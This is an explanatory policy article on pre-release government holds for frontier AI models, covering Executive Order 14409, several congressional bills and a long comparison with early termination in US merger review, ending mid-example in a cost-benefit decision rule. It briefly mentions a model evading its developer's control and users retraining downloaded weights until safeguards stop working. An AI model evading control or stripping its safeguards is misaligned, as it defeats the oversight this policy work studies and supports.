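# Early termination and fast-track clearance of pre-release AI holds

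## What a pre-release hold is and how it can end early

A pre-release hold is a fixed period in which a developer waits to release a new artificial intelligence model after telling a government body about it and giving that body access. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it, either through the developer's own service or by publishing the weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough hardware can run. Holds are meant for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials worry that such a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and they want to find out whether it can before the public has it.

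On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which made a voluntary version of the pre-release hold US policy. Several members of Congress want to make review compulsory. Under either approach, someone has to decide whether every release must wait out the full hold. Developers earn nothing from a finished model while it waits, and a repair to a faulty model may do more good the sooner it is released. But a hold offers no protection if any developer can end it just by asking.

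The developer gives notice of a planned release and provides access to the reviewer, meaning whichever government body examines the model. That access can range from a login to the developer's own service to a complete copy of the weights. The developer then waits a set number of days, after which it may release the model.

Holds differ in what happens when the set period ends. Under one design, the developer may release the model once the period has passed, whatever the reviewer thinks of it. Under the other, the developer also needs clearance, which is the reviewer's decision that the release may go ahead. Anyone who wants to end a hold early first needs to know which design applies, because a reviewer who only tracks the time may have no power to decide anything, including whether to end the hold early.

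### Four ways to shorten the wait

Suppose a developer gives notice and access on 1 March, and the hold lasts 30 days. Unless the hold ends early, the developer cannot release the model before 31 March.

*Early termination* is the reviewer's decision to end a running hold before its last day. The reviewer tests the model, concludes on 12 March that it needs no more testing, and tells the developer it can release the model.

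A *shorter review track*, often called a fast track, sets an earlier date from the start. A rule gives some class of releases ten days instead of thirty, or fewer tests, so a developer in that class can plan for 11 March before anyone has looked at its model.

An *exemption* keeps a class of releases out of the hold altogether. The developer can release on any day, and the reviewer may never hear of it unless a separate rule requires notice.

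In *after-the-fact review*, the developer gives notice and releases the model on the same day, 1 March. The reviewer examines the model while people are using it and can later reverse the release.

Early termination, a shorter track, an exemption and after-the-fact review all spare a developer some waiting, but they differ in what the reviewer knows when it allows the release. With early termination, the reviewer has at least begun to examine the particular model, and a mistake affects only that release. A shorter track or an exemption rests on a judgement made in advance about a whole class of models, so a mistake in defining the class is repeated with every release that fits it. After-the-fact review can be as thorough as a full hold, but it comes too late to prevent any harm done in the meantime. It also depends on the release being reversible, because a developer can switch off a model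 that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, and the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. This was not a planned review, but it gives an idea of how withdrawing a model affects people who have already started using it.

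### What the days are for

People who propose holds have at least three uses for the time in mind, and they seldom keep them apart.

The most obvious use of a hold is to find dangers in the model. The reviewer may know things the developer does not, such as which attack methods foreign intelligence services are using, and can test for them. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models for this purpose.

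A second use of a hold is to give people time to fix software that the model could help attackers exploit. If a model finds flaws faster than people can, every system with those flaws is exposed on the day of release, and reviewing the model does not repair them. Somebody has to search the systems, write the patches and install them. Much of the executive order is about this work. It provides for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and for early access by "trusted partners" to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* described leaked accounts of an earlier draft, in which the Pentagon would use the time to secure its own systems and warn other organisations of looming flaws. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair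 of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which provides for a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure could try a new model against their own systems before the public gets it.

The government also needs time to decide how to respond. Officials have to read the results, consult other agencies and hear from the developer. They might then ask for stronger safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use of a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting who may use it. The developer would need some days to make those changes.

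The purpose of a hold determines what can justify ending it, and a hold with several purposes can end only when all of them have been met. Suppose the reviewer finishes its tests on day 9, the agencies agree on a response on day 12, and the banks and hospitals most at risk finish patching on day 26. If the hold exists only for testing, it can end on day 9. If it also exists to protect the hospitals, a release on day 9 gives attackers the model seventeen days before the hospitals are ready.

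Test results can remove the need for the other two steps. If the tests show that the model finds no flaws that tools already in circulation would miss, the hospitals have nothing new to patch and the agencies have little to discuss. A clean result may therefore justify an early end even to a hold that exists mainly for defenders. Finishing the tests is not enough by itself, because a reviewer can also finish early by quickly finding something alarming, and the defenders then probably need as much time as possible.

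### Executive Order 14409

The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The framework applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning a model whose cyber capabilities are above a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models those are after consulting other officials, and a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development will be covered. Models below the threshold are in effect exempt, though the public cannot see where the threshold is. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capability, the order as written would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at biology.

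The framework is to let the developer of a covered model give the government access to it for "a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners.

The order's limit is "up to" 30 days, with no minimum, so a four-day review would fit its terms and nobody needs a special power to finish early. The order has no clause on waivers or on whether a modified version of a covered model needs a new review.

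The government's period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which is before the public does, and the order sets no length for the stage in between. Short summaries tend to leave this out. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, describes the access as coming up to 30 days before planned release, which a reader would naturally take to mean public release. If the reviewer finishes on day 10 and the developer keeps its public launch date, the trusted partners get the model twenty days sooner and have that much longer to find and fix flaws, so ending the period early could help defenders. If the developer also launches publicly twenty days sooner, the partners get no extra time. The order does not specify which of these should happen.

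Under Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, the section does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, and under a later clause the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The order therefore gives no agency the power to keep a developer waiting, and a developer cannot sue to get clearance. A developer can end a hold under the order on any day it likes, though one that has watched the Commerce Department restrict a competitor's models may prefer to wait until the reviewer is satisfied. The framework's terms are unknown outside government. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* relayed an Axios report that the White House had met its August deadline, but the administration has not published the result.

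The 30-day period looks like a compromise. According to ITPro's account of the draft, the administration was considering access 90 days before public launch, while some of the companies in the talks wanted 14 days. The final figure is much closer to what those companies wanted, and the scheme is voluntary.

### What the bills propose

Senator Warner's July bill would require a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. That access would include the model's weights and the software needed to run them. King & Spalding point out that the bill would not require official approval before release or oblige the provider to adopt any mitigation.

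Section 3 of the bill, which sets up this scheme, has no provision for early completion or waivers. If the NSA finished on day 5, the provider would still have to wait the remaining 16 days. The section's definition of a frontier model includes a model that "could be modified" to reach dangerous levels of performance, but the section does not specify whether a revised version of a model already submitted starts a new 21-day wait. The closest provision to an exit lets a provider contest the need to enter its model in a public registry that the bill would create, but it does not apply to the waiting period.

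A provider could also release the model before the hold ends and pay the fine. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day the model is on the market without the NSA's security guidance, and a court could presumably set it higher. The Attorney General must first give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and grant access. A company with billions in revenue might accept the minimum fine as the cost of launching early.

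By September Warner was seeking a longer period, and his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would require access 45 days before release, more than twice the July figure. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). The bill's text could not be found, so it is unclear whether a reviewer could finish before day 45.

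The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November, comes closest to a hold that ends in a decision. According to MeriTalk, developers of covered models would give the NSA access to them, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate whether a model poses cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, written when Gottheimer announced the bill in September, says only one extension would be allowed, so the longest hold would be 60 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government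 missed its deadline.

The bill would also cover deployment after "substantial modifications" to a model, which implies that lesser changes would be exempt. Neither summary mentions early completion or a waiver, and the bill's text could not be found. Whether a hold can end early depends on how the bill words the 30 days. If they are a deadline for the NSA, and its evaluation ends on day 8 with no recommendations, the developer can deploy that day. If they are a minimum wait for the developer, it must wait the full 30 days even when the evaluation ends sooner.

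Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which has no pre-release hold. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October, independent evaluators would periodically examine large developers and their models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. A judge could in principle stop a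 release before it happened, but without a waiting period, a model could be released before an evaluator had examined it.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), also relies on a power to intervene. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm's summary mentions no waiting period.

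| Instrument | Review time | The period ends at | Early completion, waiver or modified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Release to trusted partners | No clause, but no minimum either |
| Abandoned draft of the order | Reportedly 90 days | Public launch | Unknown |
| Warner, July | 21 calendar days | Entry into commerce | No clause in section 3 |
| Warner, September | 45 days | Release | Text not found |
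| Gottheimer-Lawler | 30 days, possibly 30 more | First release, or deployment after a substantial modification | Summaries mention no early completion or waiver |
| Anthropic's draft | None | Does not apply | No hold to shorten |

The figures in the second column are not directly comparable. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days under the executive order and then spent three weeks with trusted partners, officials would have had the model for 51 days before the public saw it, longer than the 45 days under Warner's bill. But the order's arrangement has less legal force than the bill, since the developer could decline it.

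None of the bills had become law by December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in a more favorable Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and that Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. A clause on early clearance would still be easy to add.

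### Three candidates for early clearance

Proposals to let some releases out early usually concern one of three kinds.

The first case is a release that looks low-risk. A company finishes a model trained mainly to transcribe and translate speech. The model is big enough to fall under the rule, but it does worse on every hacking test the company has run than models that have been on sale for a year. The company asks to launch after one week of a 30-day hold.

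Another is the minor variant, a release that derives from a model the reviewer has already cleared and that, its developer claims, adds no relevant risk. For example, a developer might take a model that went through a full review in the spring and train it a little further on several thousand insurance letters, so that it writes in one insurer's house style. The reviewer would compare the new model with the spring model, which is called the baseline. The developer would like to skip all or most of the second hold.

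The last is the urgent safety patch, a change that removes or reduces a hazard in a model already released or under review. For example, users might discover that a released model will write working code to break into computer systems if the request is formatted as a spreadsheet. By that evening, the developer might have a retrained version that refuses. If that version counts as a new release, a 30-day hold applies to it, and the developer must meanwhile either leave the faulty version running or take the service down. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor section 3 of Warner's July bill has a rule for this situation.

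## Early termination in US merger review and its suspension from 2021 to 2025

Since the late 1970s, US merger law has included a waiting period that the government can end early. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, while two agencies assess whether the deal would harm competition. In the years before 2021, the agencies ended the wait early for more than half of reported deals. They suspended this practice in February 2021, expecting the pause to be brief, but it lasted four years.

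### How a merger gets out early

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 established the waiting period. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) share responsibility for merger review. According to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, companies used to complete troubling mergers before the government had time to study them. Even when the government later proved in court that a merger was unlawful, judges often would not unwind it.

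For most deals, the process starts when the buyer and the seller each submit a form about their businesses and the transaction to both agencies. Small deals are exempt, and the basic size threshold was $126.4 million in 2025. The parties then wait 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a sale out of bankruptcy or a cash tender offer (a cash bid made directly to a company's shareholders).

The FTC describes three ways for this first waiting period to end. If neither agency acts, the period runs out and the companies may complete the deal. If either agency sees a possible problem, it can issue a "second request", a demand for more documents and data. That stops the first period, and a second one, typically 30 days, begins only when the companies have substantially complied. The third way is early termination.

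The companies never need the agencies' approval. An agency that wants to stop a merger has to go to court, and if it does nothing the companies can close the deal when the time runs out. In that respect HSR resembles Senator Warner's July bill. (Merger lawyers use the word "clearance" for something else, the arrangement by which one agency leaves an investigation to the other.)

Any party that has filed can ask for early termination. The statute, 15 U.S.C. 18a(b)(2), lets the agencies end the waiting period "in individual cases". The FTC tells companies that it grants a request only after all parties have filed, and only if both agencies have finished their review and decided against enforcement action during the waiting period. Under the implementing rule, 16 CFR 803.11, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a second request for information counts as a denial of any pending request for early termination.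 The agencies can also end a waiting period on their own initiative. Termination takes effect when they notify a requesting party by email or telephone.

The agencies must then publish the grant. The Federal Register notice *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026), which covers April 2026, lists each transaction with its parties and states that neither agency intends to act against it during the waiting period. The agencies do not declare the merger lawful, and they can still sue later. Publication may deter some companies from requesting early termination, since the list can reveal a deal they would rather keep quiet. An AI developer might mind this more than most, because competitors would learn from a published clearance that a launch was close.

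Companies that don't wait face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day at the 2025 rate, about half the minimum daily fine in Warner's July bill. Companies can break the rule even before they complete the deal. Three oil companies, XCL, Verdun and EP Energy, agreed to pay $5.6 million after the FTC alleged that EP had let the other two take over much of its daily business before the deal closed.

### Whether a company has to give a reason

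At first, the agencies expected companies to justify a request for early termination. In the FTC's *Formal Interpretation No. 5* (April 1979), the staff wrote that they would usually refuse a request unless the company could show "some special business reason" for it.

A judge considered this requirement in 1982, in a case arising from a takeover fight. General Cinema, a soft-drink bottler and cinema operator, filed on 4 February to buy up to 49.9% of Heublein, a drinks company that also ran Kentucky Fried Chicken. On 2 March Heublein filed to buy up to 49.9% of General Cinema and asked for early termination so that both companies could start buying at the same time. The FTC's Bureau of Competition had no concern about competition, but it refused because it thought Heublein had shown no special business reason and because it wanted to stay neutral in a contested takeover. General Cinema's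 waiting period ended on 6 March, while Heublein's was due to run until 2 April.

In *Heublein, Inc. v. FTC* (1982), Chief Judge Clarie found that Heublein was likely to win. He reasoned that Congress created the waiting period so the agencies could study a deal's effect on competition, and that once they had decided a deal was harmless, they had no authority to refuse early termination for a reason unrelated to competition. The ruling concerned a temporary restraining order, so the judge did not finally strike down the business-reason requirement.

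The FTC dropped the requirement five months later, with DOJ's agreement. In its *Formal Interpretation Pursuant to § 803.30 of the Premerger Notification Rules*, dated 20 August 1982, the FTC said it would normally grant a written request once all parties had filed and both agencies had decided not to act. It cited experience with the old standard as its reason and did not mention the lawsuit. By Clarie's count, the FTC had granted early termination 290 times between September 1978 and early 1982. In the late 2010s the two agencies were granting it more than 1,100 times a year, though some of that growth may reflect more deals.

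Clarie's argument works because the HSR wait has a single purpose. If an AI hold also exists to give defenders time, a reviewer could finish its tests, refuse to end the hold early, and still be acting within the hold's purpose. If Congress writes a mandatory hold, the purposes it names could determine which refusals a court would overturn. The argument also helps a company only after the reviewer has made up its mind, so the company can't use it to make a busy agency look at its filing sooner.

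### Requests and grants since 2016

The agencies publish totals by fiscal year, which begins on 1 October, so fiscal 2021 began in October 2020. They count each request and grant under the year in which the companies filed. The table counts deals rather than filings because most deals produce two filings, one from each side. The percentages are calculated from the agencies' totals.

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Requests for early termination | Granted | Share of requests granted |
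|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 1,374 | 1,102 | 80% |
| 2017 | 2,052 | 1,552 | 1,220 | 79% |
| 2018 | 2,111 | 1,500 | 1,170 | 78% |
| 2019 | 2,089 | 1,507 | 1,107 | 73% |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 1,133 | 861 | 76% |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 2,124 | 417 | 20% |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 1,345 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 780 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 858 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 911 | 265 | 29% |

Before the suspension, companies requested early termination in roughly seven out of ten deals, and the agencies granted about three-quarters of those requests. The rest were not necessarily refused on the merits, because the "not granted" total would also include requests the agencies never answered. Such a high grant rate could point to weak review, a question covered in the later discussion of routine approval. But most mergers do seem to be of little interest to the agencies. In fiscal 2025, they opened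 initial investigations in 9.7% of deals and issued second requests in 2.1%.

Companies kept requesting early termination during the suspension, perhaps because a request takes so little effort, but they did so less often. In fiscal 2023 they made 780 requests, none of which succeeded.

The time a grant took in normal years is harder to establish. The agencies' ten-year summary gives no average, and in its 1982 interpretation the FTC declined to predict how long a grant would take, saying it would depend on the agencies' workload, the complexity of the deal and the seriousness of any antitrust concerns.

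### The suspension

On 4 February 2021, two weeks after President Biden took office, the FTC announced that the agencies would grant no early terminations while they reviewed how they handled requests. It cited the change of administration and an unprecedented volume of filings for the start of a fiscal year. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the acting chairwoman, also mentioned the pandemic. She said that the law gives the agencies 30 days and that "we will presume we need those 30 days".

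The agencies had stopped granting early termination once before, in March 2020, when staff began working from home and filing moved online. They resumed after two weeks, but the FTC warned that it would grant requests only as time and resources allowed, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Announces Resumption of Early Termination for HSR Filings*.

Two Republican commissioners objected on the day of the 2021 announcement. In *Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson*, Phillips and Wilson (2021) knew of only two circumstances in which the agencies had suspended grants: government shutdowns and two weeks in March 2020. The agencies had kept granting early termination after the attacks of September 2001, through the financial crisis of 2008, and in November 2020, when filings were twice as high as a year earlier. Early termination went to deals that nobody at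 the agencies wanted to investigate, such as share purchases by index funds and small mergers in markets with plenty of competitors. If the office handling filings was understaffed, the FTC could move people there.

They also complained about how the agencies had handled the suspension. As far as they knew, the agencies had granted early termination only once in at least the two weeks before the announcement, so the suspension had begun before anyone outside the agencies was told of it. The agencies had also set no conditions for ending it.

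They wrote that filings had dropped by about 70% since November, based on preliminary numbers. But in the later annual tables, filings dropped by only about half, from 825 in November 2020 to 399 in January 2021.

In March the agencies had to make an exception. The FTC explained that they would still end waits early after a second request if the investigation had settled the agency's concerns before the companies handed over everything it asked for, or if the companies had agreed to a remedy, such as selling part of the business. In both cases the second waiting period would not have started, so without early termination the companies would have to finish producing documents that were no longer needed before they could close a deal the agency no longer opposed.

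An AI hold could have the same problem if the reviewer can stop the clock while it waits for information. A developer that has satisfied the reviewer would then need a way to end the hold without waiting for the clock to run out. It is unclear how often the merger agencies used the exception. They recorded no grants of early termination for fiscal 2023 filings, although they issued 37 second requests that year, so either they ended none of those waits early or their totals exclude such cases.

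By August 2021, even waiting the full period gave companies less assurance. The FTC had begun writing to companies whose deals it could not finish reviewing in time, warning them that they would close "at their own risk", according to the Free State Foundation (2021), a free-market think tank. Phillips later told an antitrust symposium that the FTC had no plans to bring back early termination, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Return of Early Termination of the HSR Waiting Period*.

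### The return in 2025

On 10 October 2024 the FTC voted unanimously for a longer notification form and announced that it would lift its suspension of early termination once the form took effect. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, argued that the old form gave the agencies too little information to judge a modern deal in 30 days. For example, it did not require companies to report products still in development, so the agencies could miss a company buying a future rival. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, described the new form and the end of the suspension as results of the same negotiations. In *Justice Department Concurs with Federal Trade Commission's Changes to Premerger Notification Form*, DOJ said it expected fuller filings to let the agencies decide more quickly.

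The form took effect on 10 February 2025, and notices of early termination reappeared on the FTC's website that month (Wise, *Pace Of Early Terminations Suggests Greater M&A Scrutiny*, 2025). The timing was awkward because companies had hurried to file under the old rules. The FTC received 394 filings in the last week before the change (K&L Gates, *HSR Overhaul Takes Effect*, 2025), or nearly 200 deals at two filings each, compared with 35 to 50 deals in a typical week.

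In fiscal 2025, the agencies granted 29% of requests for early termination. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) points out that the year includes several months before early termination resumed, and suggests that the agencies may still have been getting back up to speed. That explains part of the low figure, but probably not all. Companies reported 1,035 deals from March to September 2025. Even if all 265 grants went to those deals, the agencies granted early termination to about a quarter of them, compared with more than half of all deals before the suspension. Companies also requested it less often than they used to, in 45% of deals over the year.

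On 12 February 2026, a federal district court in Texas vacated (cancelled) the rule requiring the new form, and an appeals court refused to keep the rule in force while the FTC appealed. The agencies went back to accepting the old form, though companies may still use the new one. When the FTC and DOJ published their annual report in July 2026, the appeal was still pending, and the FTC was considering a new rule whatever the outcome.

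The agencies kept granting requests after the ruling, as the notice for April 2026 shows. The longer form was a political condition for bringing early termination back, but the legal power to grant it never depended on the form. Annual totals for fiscal 2026 are not yet available and should appear around July 2027 if the agencies keep to this year's timetable.

### What the suspension changed

Both critics and supporters of the suspension made claims about its effects without measuring them. Phillips and Wilson warned that delays could hurt employees, small businesses and firms in financial trouble. *Early Termination's Termination*, the American Action Forum think tank's analysis of the first full year, called the suspension a needless and costly burden but did not estimate the cost. Khan and her colleagues defended a tougher approach without showing that the suspension had helped catch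 any harmful mergers.

According to the annual figures, companies reported about 10,250 deals between February 2021 and January 2025. If half of them would otherwise have received early termination, the suspension made roughly 5,000 deals wait longer. Each delay was shorter than 30 days, because the agencies would have needed some time to read the filing anyway. For example, a deal that would have been cleared on day 12 was delayed by 18 days. Some companies may not have been ready to close before the 30 days ended, so the suspension would not have delayed them.

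There is also little sign that the extra days led to more investigations. The agencies issued second requests in 2.2% to 3.0% of deals each year from fiscal 2016 to 2020. The rate was 1.9% in 2021, 1.6% in 2022, 2.1% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024. This is weak evidence, since filings roughly doubled in the first two of those years and might have overwhelmed the staff regardless of the suspension. But if early termination had been letting many suspicious deals through, one might expect the rate to rise above its earlier range during the suspension, and it did not.

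The best evidence against easy early termination comes from mergers completed before the suspension. Khan and her colleagues cited a 2023 study by Keith Brand and others of hospital mergers completed between 2009 and 2016. Among the mergers that companies had reported to the agencies, prices rose most, on average, after those that received early termination. The agencies appear to have been quickly clearing some of the most harmful deals.

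The result needs care because the agencies did not choose at random which mergers to investigate. They may have blocked or fixed the worst of the deals they looked at closely, which would make the surviving ones look milder. The study also covers only hospitals, and it can't show what would have happened if the same deals had waited the full 30 days. Khan and her colleagues took the result as a sign that the filings had contained too little information, which seems right. If the form leaves out the fact that matters, the file is no more informative on day 30 than on day 12. An AI reviewer that lengthens its hold without asking for better evidence could likewise wait longer without learning more.

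### Why a fast track can close when filings surge

When a merger is harmless, the agencies can simply let the HSR waiting period expire, and the companies can then complete the merger. Early termination takes more work, because staff at both agencies have to review the filing sooner and be confident enough to give up the remaining days. Someone then has to notify the parties and publish the grant.

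Suppose the staff can read ten filings a day and ten arrive each day. They read each filing as it arrives, and harmless deals can be cleared in the first week. Then twenty arrive each day for ten working days. By the end, 100 filings are unread, and a company that files then waits two weeks before anyone opens its file. The staff still read everything well within 30 days, so the surge doesn't have to let a bad deal through, but it uses up the time in which harmless deals could have been cleared early. A sensible manager might also tell the staff to search the backlog for worrying deals and let the waiting period run out on the harmless ones.

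Khan and her colleagues made a similar argument in 2024. They wrote that early termination is discretionary and questioned spending staff time on it while the agencies lacked the resources for work that the law requires. This is hard to fault from the agencies' side, but it makes early termination least reliable for companies when the backlog of filings is largest.

The record only partly supports this account. The surge in filings did not close the fast track by itself, since staff were evidently still able to grant requests when officials told them to stop. Companies reported 1,016 deals from October 2020 to January 2021. If those deals received nearly all of the year's 417 grants, the agencies granted early termination to about 41% of them. That is lower than usual, but grants had almost stopped by mid-January, so deals reported that month had little chance of receiving one.

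Filing volume became a better reason for the suspension after the announcement than it had been on the day. Companies reported 363 deals in September 2021 and 575 in November, more than in any other month of the decade. In fiscal 2023 they reported 1,805, fewer than in any of the four years before the pandemic, but the agencies still granted no requests for early termination. Deals had become larger, with 24% worth at least $1 billion, up from 13% in fiscal 2019, so the average filing may have taken longer to read. That hardly seems to explain the absence of any grants, since an index fund's share purchase, for example, was presumably no harder to review in 2023 than in 2019.

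By then the suspension was a policy, and the statute gave companies little basis for challenging it. The agencies "may" end a waiting period early, but the law sets no deadline for answering a request or for resuming grants after a pause. In the 1979 interpretation, FTC staff called the provision a mandate to consider each request individually. That is hard to reconcile with refusing all requests in advance, but the FTC replaced the document in 1982.

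An AI reviewer could also suspend early termination if several developers gave notice in the same two weeks, or if a new administration wanted to review its predecessor's methods. A developer can ask for early termination, but it would be unwise to announce a launch date that depends on getting it.

### How far the comparison with mergers goes

Phillips and Wilson could be relaxed about mistakes partly because a merger can be challenged after it closes. This safeguard is limited, since the HSR Act was passed because mergers are hard to undo. But the merged company still exists, a court can give it orders, and the harm from higher prices mostly builds up over months or years.

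A developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but the harm may come much faster than harm from a merger, and withdrawing the model does not recover what attackers have already stolen. The comparison fails for published weights, because no order can remove every copy.

Whether to end a hold early depends on the chance that the remaining days would reveal a problem, multiplied by the harm that finding it would prevent. In an invented example, ending a hold 18 days early is worth $36 million, and further tests have a 1 in 100 chance of finding a serious problem. Ending the hold early breaks even if missing the problem would do $3.6 billion of damage. A bad merger that costs customers $50 million before a court stops it is far below that level, so ending the merger review early looks like a good bet. A cyberattack on many hospitals at once might be well above it.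 Since the developer gets most of the benefit and the public bears most of the harm, a reviewer might reasonably want the expected benefit to be much larger than the expected harm.

The two systems also cover different kinds of cases. A merger falls under HSR mainly because it is large, and size is a weak predictor of harm to competition, so it is unsurprising that most reported deals turn out to be harmless. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 selects models for their cyber capability, so it should already exclude most harmless ones. A reviewer that ended the hold early for three-quarters of covered models would have to explain why the threshold had included them.

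The evidence also differs. Merging companies already know much of what a reviewer needs, such as what they sell and who their competitors are, and a better form can get them to disclose it. An AI developer may not know what its own model can do until somebody tests it, so a better form wouldn't produce that information. This makes it harder to end a hold after reading the paperwork, which is how the merger agencies could clear so many deals early.

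A merger that may substantially lessen competition is illegal whether or not the companies had to report it, and an agency that ends its review early can still sue under the same law. Executive Order 14409 creates no comparable rule against releasing a dangerous model. If a reviewer cleared such a model early by mistake, the order alone would provide no legal basis for acting against it afterward.

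## Deciding that a release is low-risk

A reviewer deciding whether to end an AI hold early usually has a few days of test results and whatever the developer has submitted. From these it has to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous and whether the remaining days would reveal anything new. A screen is a short set of checks that sorts releases into those that might leave early and those that need the rest of the hold.

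### What a quick screen can use

The most direct evidence is the model's score on tests of dangerous skills, such as breaking into a practice network, compared with a threshold fixed beforehand. Executive Order 14409 uses such a threshold to decide which models it covers. Every model in the hold has already exceeded it, so ending a hold early would require a second, higher threshold, and models that score below that one would qualify. If the second threshold were classified like the first, developers could not tell in advance whether their models would qualify. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the existing standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors, but concedes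 that this would take more time.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers set their own risk thresholds. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and according to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each developer defines measurable risk tiers, mainly by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, partly because tests can understate what a model can do. A reviewer following the same principle would not clear a model that scored 49 against a limit of 50.

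A screen can also compare the new model with models already on the market. If anyone can download a model that is just as good at hacking, releasing another adds little to what attackers can already do. The Code similarly exempts a model from its requirements for security against theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A comparison with a hosted model, which runs only on its developer's servers, is weaker evidence. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and switch the model off, so attackers may not have access to its full abilities.

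The reviewer needs a separate comparison for each kind of danger, because a good result on one is little evidence about the others. The speech model from the first section was poor at hacking, but it might be better than any model on the market at imitating a particular person's voice. The Code lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

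Planned safeguards are harder to judge in a few days, and they are weak evidence until somebody has tried to get around them. Under the Code, developers must test their safeguards against deliberate attacks and report the risk both with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. The second figure is more useful for a quick decision, because if the model can't do anything dangerous even without safeguards, the reviewer doesn't need to assess how well they work. Otherwise, the case for release depends on the safeguards, and testing them properly might take up much of the hold.

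Which safeguards count depends on how people will access the model. A developer that hosts its own model can keep its filters running and improve them later. People who download the weights can run the model without the filters and train it until it stops refusing. The reviewer should therefore test a downloadable model as though it had no safeguards. The same model might qualify for early release as a hosted service but not as a download, in which case the developer could start with the hosted version while the reviewer finishes reviewing the weights.

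### The decision rule

The break-even calculation for mergers in the previous section took the chance of finding a problem as given. With a screen, the reviewer can estimate it in two parts. It should end the hold early when:

p × s × L + B < D × T

- p is the chance that the model has a serious danger even though it passed the screen.
- s is the chance that the remaining days would reveal that danger, if it exists.
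- L is the loss that the danger would cause.
- B is the value of the further time to defenders, such as hospitals installing patches.
- D is the cost of each day of delay.
- T is the number of days left.

The left side is what waiting is worth, and the right side is what it costs.

In an invented example, 2% of the models that enter the hold are seriously dangerous. The screen correctly passes 90% of harmless models (its specificity). If it misses a danger, the remaining 20 days of the hold have a 50% chance of revealing it. A danger that goes undetected would cause $10 billion in losses. Defenders need no extra time. Delay costs $1 million a day, so waiting out the hold would cost $20 million.

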